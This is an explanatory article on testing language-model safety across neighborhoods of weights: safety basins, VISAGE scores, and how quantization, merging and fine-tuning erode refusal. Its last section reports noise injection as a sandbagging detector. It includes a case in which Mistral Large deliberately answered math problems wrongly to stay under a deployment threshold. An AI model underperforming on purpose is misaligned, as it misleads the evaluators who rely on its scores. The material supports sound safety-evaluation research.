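# Evaluating a Model's Behavior Across a Neighborhood of Its Weights

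## What it means to test a region of weights

Evaluating a model across a neighborhood of its weights means measuring whether a behavior persists when the weights change a little. The weights, written together as θ, are the numbers that define the model. A language model uses them to compute, from the text it is given, a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the model gives high probability to the text in its training data. The number of weights, d, is in the billions for large language models.

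Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it its general ability. A later stage, alignment, gives it habits such as declining to help with a crime. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their own to suit it to a task.

To test safety, an evaluator picks a fixed set of prompts, collects the model's answers and has a judge (a person, another model or a simple program) mark each one acceptable or not. The safety score S(θ) is the share marked acceptable. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, write it as an average over the prompts x:

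S(θ) = average over x of O(answer of model θ to x),

where O is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the prompts and the judge as well as on the weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained stock refusal phrases. On 80 prompts the score can only move in steps of 1.25 points.

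An evaluator who reports S(θ) has tested one point in a d-dimensional space, but the models people later use often have different weights.

### Why one test may not carry over

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually rounded copies of the model that somebody evaluated. In 4-bit rounding, or quantization, each weight is replaced with one of sixteen permitted values, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent and the rounded copy with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so the result was not a clear gain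 in safety. But when Kaya forced Qwen2.5-3B to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the rounded copy continued into harmful content on 24.2 percent of requests, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift.

Checks of general quality can miss such changes. Kaya built a version of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the rounding error. The probability it gave to ordinary reference text barely changed, but it complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an earlier finding that rounding can bring back up to 83 percent of the sensitive information that developers had trained a model to forget.

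Merging, another common change, combines fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights, most simply by averaging them. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B. One graded the harmfulness of medical prompts with 77.0 percent accuracy, and the other refused 88.0 percent of jailbreak attacks. Their plain average still refused 81.1 percent of attacks but graded only 12.7 percent of prompts correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four grades. The best of three other merging methods graded 12.9 percent correctly. This is a case study of one small model and one pair of skills, but it shows that a merged model does not always inherit its parents' test results.

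Fine-tuning can do even more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary examples with no harmful content, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) adds accidental changes, such as hardware faults, to these deliberate ones.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that fully re-evaluating a model after every change is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long, or needs data that is no longer available. Developers who publish weights also never see most of the copies that others make, so they cannot retest them. These problems motivate interest in a test whose result would cover a whole region of weights in advance.

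### Neighborhoods and their sizes

A neighborhood is a specified set of weight settings around θ. A perturbation is the change from θ to one of these settings. Unless stated otherwise, its size is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight). Four neighborhood shapes are common.

| Neighborhood | Definition | A change it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius r | every θ′ whose distance from θ is at most r | any update of known total length |
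| Box of half-width b | every θ′ in which no single weight has moved by more than b | rounding to the nearest point of a grid with spacing 2b |
| Gaussian cloud of scale σ | θ + ε, where each entry of ε is an independent random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | error with no preferred direction |
| Path | the points θ(t) for t from 0 to 1, for example (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ | blending two models in varying proportions |

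A path is the easiest of these to examine because it has only one dimension, so a modest number of evaluations can cover it closely. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a sweep along the straight line between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned weights of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of pre-trained weights rose, scores on a toxicity test got worse, then leveled off near the pre-trained model's score, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. These results apply only to points on the line.

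Unlike the other regions, the Gaussian cloud is a probability distribution and has no edge. Every possible weight setting has a nonzero density under it, so a claim about "every point in the cloud" would be a claim about every model of that architecture. Averaging over weights requires a distribution, but a worst-case claim requires a bounded set such as a ball, a box or a path.

The size of a region is easy to misread in billions of dimensions. A box of half-width 0.003 around a model with 7 billion weights has faces 0.003 from its center, but its corners are 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251 away. Researchers also measure size in different ways. Peng and colleagues scale a random direction to the length of the weights in each layer, so a setting of 0.5 means a perturbation half as long as the weights themselves. That number has to be converted before it can be compared with an absolute σ.

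### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a developer announces that a model "stays safe under changes to its weights". That could mean any of four things.

A test of a region could be an estimate from samples, in which the developer draws some neighbors at random, scores each one and reports the mean. Peng and colleagues did this with three random directions per model, after finding for one model that the average over three was close to the average over eight. Such an estimate is useful for comparing models, but on its own it provides no guarantee.

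It could be a statistical bound on the share of bad neighbors. Here the developer first fixes a threshold, calls a neighbor bad if its score falls below it, and then shows with stated confidence that at most some fraction p of neighbors are bad. Chen and colleagues, drawing 100,000 samples, concluded with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B at its full value at a scale of 0.01. (The scale is hard to square with the raw values they report for one direction, where the safety score holds at its maximum only up to 0.001.)

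A bound on the average is different because it allows some neighbors to score much lower. For the same model, Chen and colleagues put the mean safety score over a cloud with σ = 0.003 at 0.9 or higher. A mean of exactly 0.9 could come from a cloud in which every neighbor refuses nine in ten harmful requests, or from one in which nine in ten neighbors refuse all of them and the rest refuse none. The bound on the mean guarantees only that at most 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, of neighbors score 0.5 or less.

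In the strongest sense, testing a region means producing a worst-case certificate, a proof that S(θ′) stays above a stated level for every θ′ in the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define their target as a connected region around θ in which every weight setting provably meets a stated requirement. Sampling cannot prove this without also knowing how fast the score can change between the sampled points. A search can rule out a certificate by finding a single point in the region where the score falls below the stated level. Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to look for the most damaging direction at the same length as their random noise, and every capability they measured had collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. A search that finds no such point does not establish a certificate, because a better search might find one.

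The estimate and the two statistical bounds are average-case claims about randomly drawn settings. They describe either the mean across those settings or what holds for most of them. A certificate is a worst-case claim, so it also covers the setting an adversary would pick.

### What 300 clean draws establish

If a fraction p of the neighbors in a cloud are bad, the chance that n independent draws are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if 1 percent or more of the neighbors were bad, 300 draws would all be good less than 5 percent of the time. A tester who sees no bad neighbors in 300 draws can therefore say, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of the neighbors are bad.

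Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. The risk is then probably below 3/n, though not necessarily zero. An upper limit can also be calculated when some neighbors fail. With 3 bad neighbors among 300, the exact binomial calculation (the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Chen and colleagues use) gives a limit of about 2.6 percent.

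The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. Three hundred draws give the same bound for a model with seven weights as for one with seven billion, which makes the method practical at any scale. The work is in generating and judging the answers. Testing 300 neighbors on 80 prompts each requires 24,000 answers, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million neighbors and 240 million answers.

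But the 1 percent is a share of random draws from one particular cloud, and people do not choose their weights by drawing from it. Rounding produces an error that depends on the weights themselves, fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss, and an attacker searches for weights at which the model stops refusing. Any of these may reach a point in a set that makes up a trillionth of the cloud, or far less, and the 300 clean draws would almost certainly have missed that set.

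### Why random noise barely tests any one direction

The geometry of high dimensions determines how small such a set can be. Let ε be a noise vector with d independent entries, each with standard deviation σ. Its expected squared length is dσ², so its length is close to σ√d. For d = 7 billion and σ = 0.003, that is about 251, which is also the size Chen and colleagues give for this cloud. The length has a standard deviation of only about σ/√2, or 0.002, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell about 251 away from θ.

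If we choose a direction before drawing the noise, as a vector u of length 1, the component of ε along u is the sum of the products uᵢεᵢ. This sum is also Gaussian, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the uᵢ², which equals σ². Its typical size is therefore 0.003, however many weights the model has. The noise is long only because it has a small component in each of 7 billion perpendicular directions. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine between two random directions as √(2/(πd)), which is about 0.00001 here, so the two directions are practically at right angles.

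Suppose a model refuses every harmful request until its weights have moved 0.03 along u, and refuses none beyond that point. A noise vector would expose this fault only if its component along u were at least ten standard deviations out, which has a probability below 1 in 10²³. The model would therefore pass any feasible random test, even though its breaking point is 0.03 from θ, less than one eight-thousandth of the distance that the noise moves the weights.

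Real updates are large by this measure. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench moved the weights by 0.071 in one run, and fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved them by 3.14 in another. Both distances are tiny compared with the noise vector's total length of 251, but along their own directions the updates go about 24 and 1,000 times as far as the noise typically does. Increasing the noise does not help much, because for a typical draw to reach 0.071 along a given direction, σ would have to be about 0.071 and the whole vector about 5,900 long. In the same experiments, the model's coding score had already dropped to zero at a noise scale of 0.006.

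Random noise is a good test for damage that builds up over many directions at once. The noise's component within a fixed set of k perpendicular directions has length about σ√k, which is 3 for a million directions when σ = 0.003. A behavior that depended on a large part of the weights being exactly right would therefore fail quickly. However, the noise misses sensitivity concentrated in a few directions.

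For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya built six imitation rounding errors of the same size as the real one, three by shuffling the real error and three from Gaussian noise. The imitations lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 1.1 points on average, while the real error lowered it by about 10. Scaling the real error up or down changed compliance almost in proportion. Reversing its sign raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, though that result was not statistically significant on its own. Six imitations is a small sample, and their effects ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with the shuffled errors averaging about half the real shift. Even so, the average across all six gave almost no indication of the real error's effect, and no adversary had chosen that error.

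For a model with billions of weights, the question is which of the four claims testers can establish, over how large a region, and with how much computation. Radius alone is not an adequate measure of the region's size, because a model can withstand a random move of length 251 and still fail after a chosen move of length 0.03.

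## How refusal holds up under random weight noise

Much of the research on refusal under random noise builds on a 2024 experiment by Peng and colleagues. They perturbed the weights of four open chat models from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families, each model having 7 or 8 billion weights. These models came out in 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept the method.

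### The safety basin

Before adding random noise, Peng and colleagues moved LLaMA2's weights in small steps from the pre-trained model to the chat model, scoring refusals along the way. Refusal stayed level for some distance around the chat model, even though earlier work had suggested that any movement away from it might make it less safe. That work had shown that a little fine-tuning can destroy refusal.

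To see whether this held in other directions, they drew a Gaussian random number for every weight and rescaled the result layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here dᵢ holds the random numbers for layer i, θᵢ holds that layer's weights, and the bars denote length. Without the rescaling, the same noise could overwhelm a layer of small weights and barely change a layer of large ones. The perturbed model has weights θ + αd̂. In a layer whose weights have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.02, setting α to 0.1 adds noise with σ = 0.002.

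They divided each axis into 20 steps. At each step the model answered the 80 AdvBench requests, and every answer the keyword check did not recognize as a refusal counted as a successful attack. Decoding was deterministic, so any differences in the answers between steps came from the weights.

For all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original value while α was small and then rose almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. Its depth and width differed between models. It also appeared when they perturbed the weights along two random directions at once.

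*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin using two random directions, d̂₁ and d̂₂. The basin is the set of pairs (α, β), within stated limits, for which attack success stays at or below a threshold when the weights are θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂. This makes it a region of a two-dimensional slice through weight space, and choosing different directions gives a different basin.

### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues condensed each curve into one number, which they called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). If A(α) is the attack success rate in percent, then

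VISAGE = average of [100 − A(α)] for α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, subject to A(α) < 100.

The quantity in brackets is the safety score as a percentage. The range stops at half the length of the weights because the models were completely broken beyond that. With three directions, 20 steps and 80 prompts, one score takes about 4,800 answers.

Before any perturbation, the four models had almost the same attack success rate. VISAGE spread them out:

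| Model | Attack success on 520 AdvBench prompts | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 or 73.26 |

LLaMA3 has no default system prompt (the instructions that a developer places before a conversation), so it ran with LLaMA2's. The attack success rates correspond to 2, 1, 6 and 13 harmful answers, and a one-answer difference is too small to rank the top two models. Their VISAGE scores differ by five points, in the opposite order. The paper gives Vicuna a score of 73.26 beside its fine-tuning results and 77.37 beside its system-prompt results, and doesn't explain the difference. Vicuna comes last either way, but the 4.1-point discrepancy is larger than the gap between LLaMA2 and Mistral.

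The condition A(α) < 100 affects what VISAGE measures. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth within the basin and leave measures of width to future work. That description fits an average that skips every point where all the attacks succeeded. Suppose a model refuses every attack when α is within 0.2 of zero and none beyond that. If the average skips the failed points, the model's VISAGE is 100, the same as for a model that refuses every attack out to 0.4. If the failed points count as zeros, the two models score 40 and 80. Later papers treat VISAGE as a measure of the basin's width or volume, which makes sense only if the average includes the failed points.

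A VISAGE score depends on the system prompt as well as the model. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's score dropped from 74.11 to 20.78 when the researchers removed its default prompt, a far larger change than any difference between the models in the table. LLaMA2's prompt, which asks explicitly for safe answers, raised the scores of three other models but lowered Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2's from 82.04 to 73.69, contrary to the paper's conclusion that this prompt improves safety universally.

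### Whether VISAGE predicts harm after fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE to estimate the risk of fine-tuning before anyone has chosen the data, and tested it on two models. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2, 90.2 and 95.4 percent of the 520 requests. Vicuna, which had the lower VISAGE score, complied more often each time, as predicted, with 89.2, 94.0 and 96.7 percent. But the gaps are only 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points, and both models had lost nearly all their refusals. Two models also give only one ranking to predict, and a random guess would be right half the time.

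Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide another check in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two newer models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. For each run they picked 3,000 examples by gradient size, meaning how much training on an example would change the weights. They measured VISAGE along 100 random directions.

| Model | Examples used for fine-tuning | VISAGE | Attack success |
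|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | none | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | medium gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | random choice | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | largest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, attacks succeed more often when VISAGE is lower. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the unperturbed model's attack success rate is the center point of the curve that VISAGE averages. VISAGE did poorly at predicting which model would be safer after fine-tuning. Qwen started with the higher score but had the higher attack success rate after all three kinds of fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues calibrated the range of α separately for each model, so the two starting scores may not be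 comparable. If they aren't, a developer can't use VISAGE, measured this way, to decide which model is safer to fine-tune.

The score looks more useful for comparing versions of a single model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly in four ways and scored the resulting models over the original range of ±0.5. The model fine-tuned with plain LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, had a VISAGE score of 21.1 and gave harmful answers to 24.7 percent of requests. Two existing protective methods, Vaccine and SaLoRA, scored 28.8 and 32.1, with harmful rates of 19.3 and 3.4 percent. The paper's own method scored 56.1, with a harmful rate of 1.5 percent. SaLoRA and the new method are almost equally safe at the tested weights but 24 points apart on VISAGE, so the score reflects a difference in the neighborhood that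 an ordinary test would miss.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, however. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Dolly has a VISAGE of 57.0 in one of these studies (with randomly chosen examples) and 21.1 in the other. The two studies used different amounts of data and different training setups.

VISAGE also does not account for what the fine-tuning data contains. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) computes an overlap score from the fine-tuning dataset, and reports that this score separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when all the weights were open to training. Bach and colleagues note that VISAGE takes too much compute to run repeatedly during training, and that it cannot guide training through gradients because it is not differentiable. Testing 100 directions, with 20 steps per direction and 80 prompts at each step, would take 160,000 answers.

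### Basins for other abilities and larger models

Chen and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. Besides refusal on AdvBench, they tested general knowledge (MMLU), math word problems (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). They added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight without rescaling it by layer, so their horizontal axis shows σ itself.

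All three models had basins for all four abilities, though the widths varied. In Llama and Qwen, refusal withstood about as much noise as general knowledge did. In Mistral the safety basin was much narrower, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning on new data is more likely to damage its refusals.

The paper describes scores inside a basin as literally unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, the math and general-knowledge scores stayed constant up to σ = 0.0015 along the one direction for which the paper lists values. The programming score fell gradually from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004, then dropped sharply to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

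Basins also widened with model size. Across six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, showed a smooth curve with hardly any flat part. The largest, with 32 billion, had basins nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion model. Because the length of a noise vector also grows with the square root of the number of weights, a noise vector with twice the σ in the 32-billion model is roughly 4.3 times as long as one in the 7-billion model. Peng and colleagues had seen the same trend between LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, with noise measured relative to the weights, so the trend does not depend on the choice of unit. However, the evidence comes from only two families of models, and neither study tested a model with more than 32 billion weights.

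The same pattern appeared in three models that process images as well as text. Reading text in pictures had the widest basin, while harder visual reasoning and refusal of hateful requests degraded under less noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that abilities a model acquires late in training are more fragile, but they have no firm explanation for why basins exist.

### How common the basin is, and at what noise scale

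Chen and colleagues plot one random direction per model. To find out how typical such a direction is, they ran a statistical test. A direction passes at a given σ only if its score there equals the best score on the curve, so a single extra harmful answer makes it fail. By this test, more than 90 percent of directions pass for Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.01, and more than 65 percent pass at σ = 0.02.

They also tested a softer criterion that requires only that the average score over the noise stay close to the original score. This version takes far less compute because each sample needs only one perturbed model and one prompt.

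With 100,000 independent samples, the statistical error is only about a quarter of a percentage point. The noise scale is less certain, because the paper gives several values that do not agree:

| Result for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench | Noise scale given |
|---|---|
| Safety score stays at 1 along the listed direction | up to 0.001 |
| More than 90 percent of directions pass | 0.01, although the settings describe a range from 0 to 0.003 |
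| More than 65 percent of directions pass | 0.02 |
| Average safety score is at least 0.9 | 0.003 in the main text, 0.03 in the appendix |

These values cannot all be right. If more than 90 percent of neighbors had a perfect score at σ = 0.01, the average there would be above 0.9. There would then have been no reason to claim an average of 0.9 only at σ = 0.003 in the main text, since a larger σ would have strengthened the theorem that follows.

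Dividing 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 by ten removes every conflict in the table. The 90 percent result then applies at 0.001, where the listed safety score is still 1, and the result for the average applies at 0.003, as in the main text. All the scales then fall within the range described in the settings. The paper does not confirm a tenfold error, but the cautious reading is 0.001 for the strict test and 0.003 for the average. For a model with 7 billion weights, these scales correspond to perturbations with lengths of about 84 and 251.

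Up to 10 percent of random directions may still fail the strict test, and the test does not cover the rare, far more damaging directions that an optimizer can find.

### Does general ability have a basin too?

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin is unique to safety. They tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) while moving its weights along one random direction, and the scores changed gradually with no sudden drop. The algebra score peaked at α = 0.2 and the foreign policy score at α = 0.15, rather than at the original weights.

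Chen and colleagues, who found basins for every ability they tested, attribute the disagreement to the metric. They say the earlier study used benchmarks that score a model by likelihood, the probability it assigns to the correct answer. They instead had the model write an answer and marked it right or wrong. When they switched to a likelihood benchmark, their curve for Qwen2.5-7B became smooth.

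A small example shows how a metric can produce a basin. Suppose a model always picks the more probable of two first words, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. Without noise, it gives the refusal a probability of 0.9, and with some noise this drops to 0.7. The likelihood loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.36, but the model still refuses. It complies only when the probability falls below 0.5. If this happens at about the same noise level for most prompts, the safety score will stay flat and then drop suddenly, even though the loss rises throughout.

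A safety score can therefore stay flat while the margin shrinks. *Aligned but Fragile* instead measures robustness as the average loss under Gaussian noise minus the loss without it, a gap that can grow before any answer changes. The paper also reports that simple perturbations can substantially raise attack success, which the choice of metric cannot explain. This result could still be consistent with a basin, because noise that moves a model outside the basin will destroy refusal in any of these experiments.

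Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect. They asked nine perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, with each copy always choosing its most probable next token. All nine refused in different words, so the noise was strong enough to change the text but not the decision to refuse. They used only one prompt, so the result illustrates the point but doesn't establish it.

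The difference in metrics is probably only part of the explanation. MMLU is usually scored by the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, which also involves a threshold, even if a program picks each answer by comparing likelihoods. The two studies also used different models and kinds of noise. Still, one direction and three school subjects are weak evidence that only safety has a basin. The broader evidence from Chen and colleagues favors basins for other abilities too, at least in models with about 7 billion weights or more on tasks with right or wrong answers.

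### Broken models and unsafe models

Keyword scoring can overstate how often attacks succeed, especially under noise. If a perturbation damages a model so badly that it writes nonsense, the output will contain no refusal phrase, and the program will count it as a successful attack. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, LLaMA2-7B-chat produced strings of disconnected words when asked for a guide to making computer viruses. A model in that state is too broken to be dangerous in the way a high attack success rate suggests.

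To check for this, Peng and colleagues measured perplexity, a standard indicator of fluency, on 80 general prompts. It stayed low except where α was above 0.4 or below −0.4. At α = −0.25, the model solved an arithmetic problem correctly and then began writing the virus guide, so it was both capable and unsafe. At α = 0.25 on the same line, it refused to write the guide but failed to solve the arithmetic problem. The loss of refusal near the basin's edge is therefore partly genuine, but the high-perplexity regions make up a fifth of the range that VISAGE averages over.

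They also replaced the keyword program with LLaMAGuard 2, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and added a second set of prompts covering 11 prohibited uses. The basin shape remained, which is reassuring because a harmful-content classifier should be less likely than a keyword program to flag nonsense.

Keyword matching can also label a response a refusal when it isn't one. The pre-trained LLaMA2, which has had no safety training, seemed to refuse some requests when the researchers used the chat model's prompt format. It was repeating the system prompt, whose wording matched the list of refusal phrases.

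A stronger judge reduces such errors but does not remove the problem. *DataShield* (2026), a study of risky fine-tuning data, has GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counts only grades 4 and 5 as unsafe. It repeats the evaluation with a second judge, citing evidence that such judges differ substantially in reliability. Under this scheme, nonsense would probably get a low grade and count as safe, so a model broken by noise could score as safer than a working one. An evaluator who perturbs weights needs to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

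Some researchers keep the perturbations small enough to avoid breaking the model. *LoX* (2025) plots attack success along directions chosen from safety training and fine-tuning, and limits the range because larger values break the model. This keeps the plot interpretable, but where the plot ends depends on the authors' judgment of what counts as broken.

### What a few directions and 80 prompts leave out

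Three random directions reveal little about how common bad directions are. If 63 percent of directions were bad, three draws would still all be good about 5 percent of the time. The three curves used for a VISAGE score can give a fair estimate of an average if directions resemble one another, but they cannot show that bad directions are rare. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples, which is enough to estimate how common bad directions are for the one model and one benchmark they tested.

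The grid is also coarse. Its twenty steps between −0.5 and 0.5 are about 0.05 apart, so a drop that looks vertical might be a steep slope between two neighboring points. A narrow dip inside the basin could also fall between points and go unnoticed.

Testing more random directions does not make up for a small set of prompts. Even if the 80 requests were a random sample from a larger population, a model that refused all of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 3.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the requests are the first 80 entries on a list, and all are blunt demands for harmful content. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that slight changes to prompts shifted attack success by statistically significant amounts in every model it tested, regardless of the alignment method. A basin measured with one phrasing may therefore have a different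 width with another, or hardly exist.

### Jailbreaks on slightly perturbed weights

A small amount of weight noise can make a model safer against jailbreak prompts. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2 and Vicuna with prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, that two automated attack methods had produced specifically against those models. Only six prompts were available for LLaMA2, and four of them worked on the unperturbed model. For both models, some nearby weight settings resisted the prompts much better than the original weights did.

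One likely reason is that the attack methods had tuned each prompt to details of a particular model that even slight noise disturbs. Selection probably contributes too, because the collection holds prompts that had already succeeded against the original weights, so changing the weights can lower their success rate more than it can raise it. There are also only six prompts, so each one shifts the rate by almost 17 points. On a much larger set of jailbreak prompts, Kaya's simulated rounding errors barely lowered compliance on average.

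The finding suggests a simple defense, in which a developer adds a little random noise to the weights before the model answers. Peng and colleagues call this defense naive because an attacker could tune one prompt until it works on both the original model and several perturbed copies.

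## Weight noise as a test for hidden ability

Adding a little random noise to a model's weights can raise its score if the model can do a task but holds back during a test, because the noise may disrupt whatever is holding it back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a test for sandbagging. The paper defines a sandbagging model as one that scores meaningfully below its real ability because its developer or the model itself deliberately caused it to.

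Companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities and use the scores to help decide on restrictions. A developer who wants to avoid those restrictions has a reason to keep the scores low, and a model with goals of its own might too. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or is not showing it, and the model's answers alone may not reveal which.

### How the test works

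Tice and colleagues assume that, except in very rare cases, noise should not substantially improve a model that is already doing its best. They also assume that noise in a sandbagging model will sometimes disrupt the holding back while leaving much of the ability intact, so the score goes up.

To run the test, an evaluator needs permission to change the weights but does not have to see their values, which suits an outside auditor. The evaluator raises σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. At each step, a program adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights and the noisy copy takes the whole benchmark. Tice and colleagues stop at 0.01 because their models became incoherent beyond it. One sweep produces 100 noisy copies, and five sweeps with different random seeds produce 500. They then compute the improvement ratio

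φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score that any noisy copy reached. A ratio of 1 means that no copy beat the original. The result of the test is the largest ratio from the five sweeps.

The sweep is necessary because the useful amount of noise varies a lot. It was 0.0004 for Mistral-7B on a general-knowledge test, 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B on the same test, and 0.0052 for a DeepSeek math model on word problems.

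For some of the models, Tice and colleagues used a faster method that adds noise through small LoRA matrices of rank 8. They describe the two methods as mathematically equivalent, but their conversion formula matches only the typical size of the change to a single weight. Rank-8 noise changes each weight matrix along only eight directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the strongest of these has about eleven times the effect of the strongest direction in independent noise of the same total length. Results from the two methods may therefore differ even when the stated σ is the same.

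### What the noise recovered

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When Mistral-7B was trying to answer correctly, its improvement ratio on WMDP was 1.045. If its normal score had been 50 percent, the best noisy copy would have scored 52.3 percent. When the same model was sandbagging, the ratio was 2.481, enough to lift a score of 20 percent to 49.6 percent. (The 50 and the 20 are invented to show the arithmetic.)

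| Model | Benchmark | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | 1.045 | 2.481 |
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (math word problems) | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 (school science) | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K, 30 problems | 1.075 | 1.515 |

A password-locked model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a certain password, so an experimenter can compare how the same weights behave with and without it. Across all models and benchmarks in the study, the highest ratio for a model showing its full ability was 1.143, and the lowest for a sandbagging model was 1.178. A single cutoff would separate the two groups, but the gap between them is only 0.035.

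The result for Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, is the most interesting because it did badly without being told to. Its instructions asked for maximum performance, but while looking through some files, it found a note stating that a model that did too well on the math questions would not be deployed. It then solved 66.6 percent of 30 word problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to stay under the threshold. Two noisy copies solved all 30 without mentioning the note's incentive in their reasoning.

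Luck is a poor explanation for a perfect score, even on only 30 problems. If the model's average chance of solving a problem had stayed at two thirds after noise was added, the chance of a given copy solving all 30 would have been at most about 1 in 190,000. Among 500 copies, the chance of even one perfect score, let alone two, would have been less than 0.3 percent.

Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to label a model as sandbagging or not from the ratio φ alone. They tested it on each model after training it on the others. It was right 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for a simpler linear classifier. This shows that the ratio also works on models outside the training data, but those models were sandbagging in much the same ways as the ones in it.

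The figure also depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose the program is wrong about 3.8 percent of both kinds of model, and one model in a hundred is sandbagging. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag about 376, so only about one in five flagged models would be sandbagging.

### Why the ratio is hard to interpret

The ratio depends heavily on the model's score without noise. A model that scores 80 percent without noise can't have a ratio above 1.25, because no copy can score more than 100 percent. Phi-3-medium could reach a ratio of 10.286 only because its score without noise was below 10 percent. Some of the gap between honest and sandbagging models therefore comes from using a ratio as the measure.

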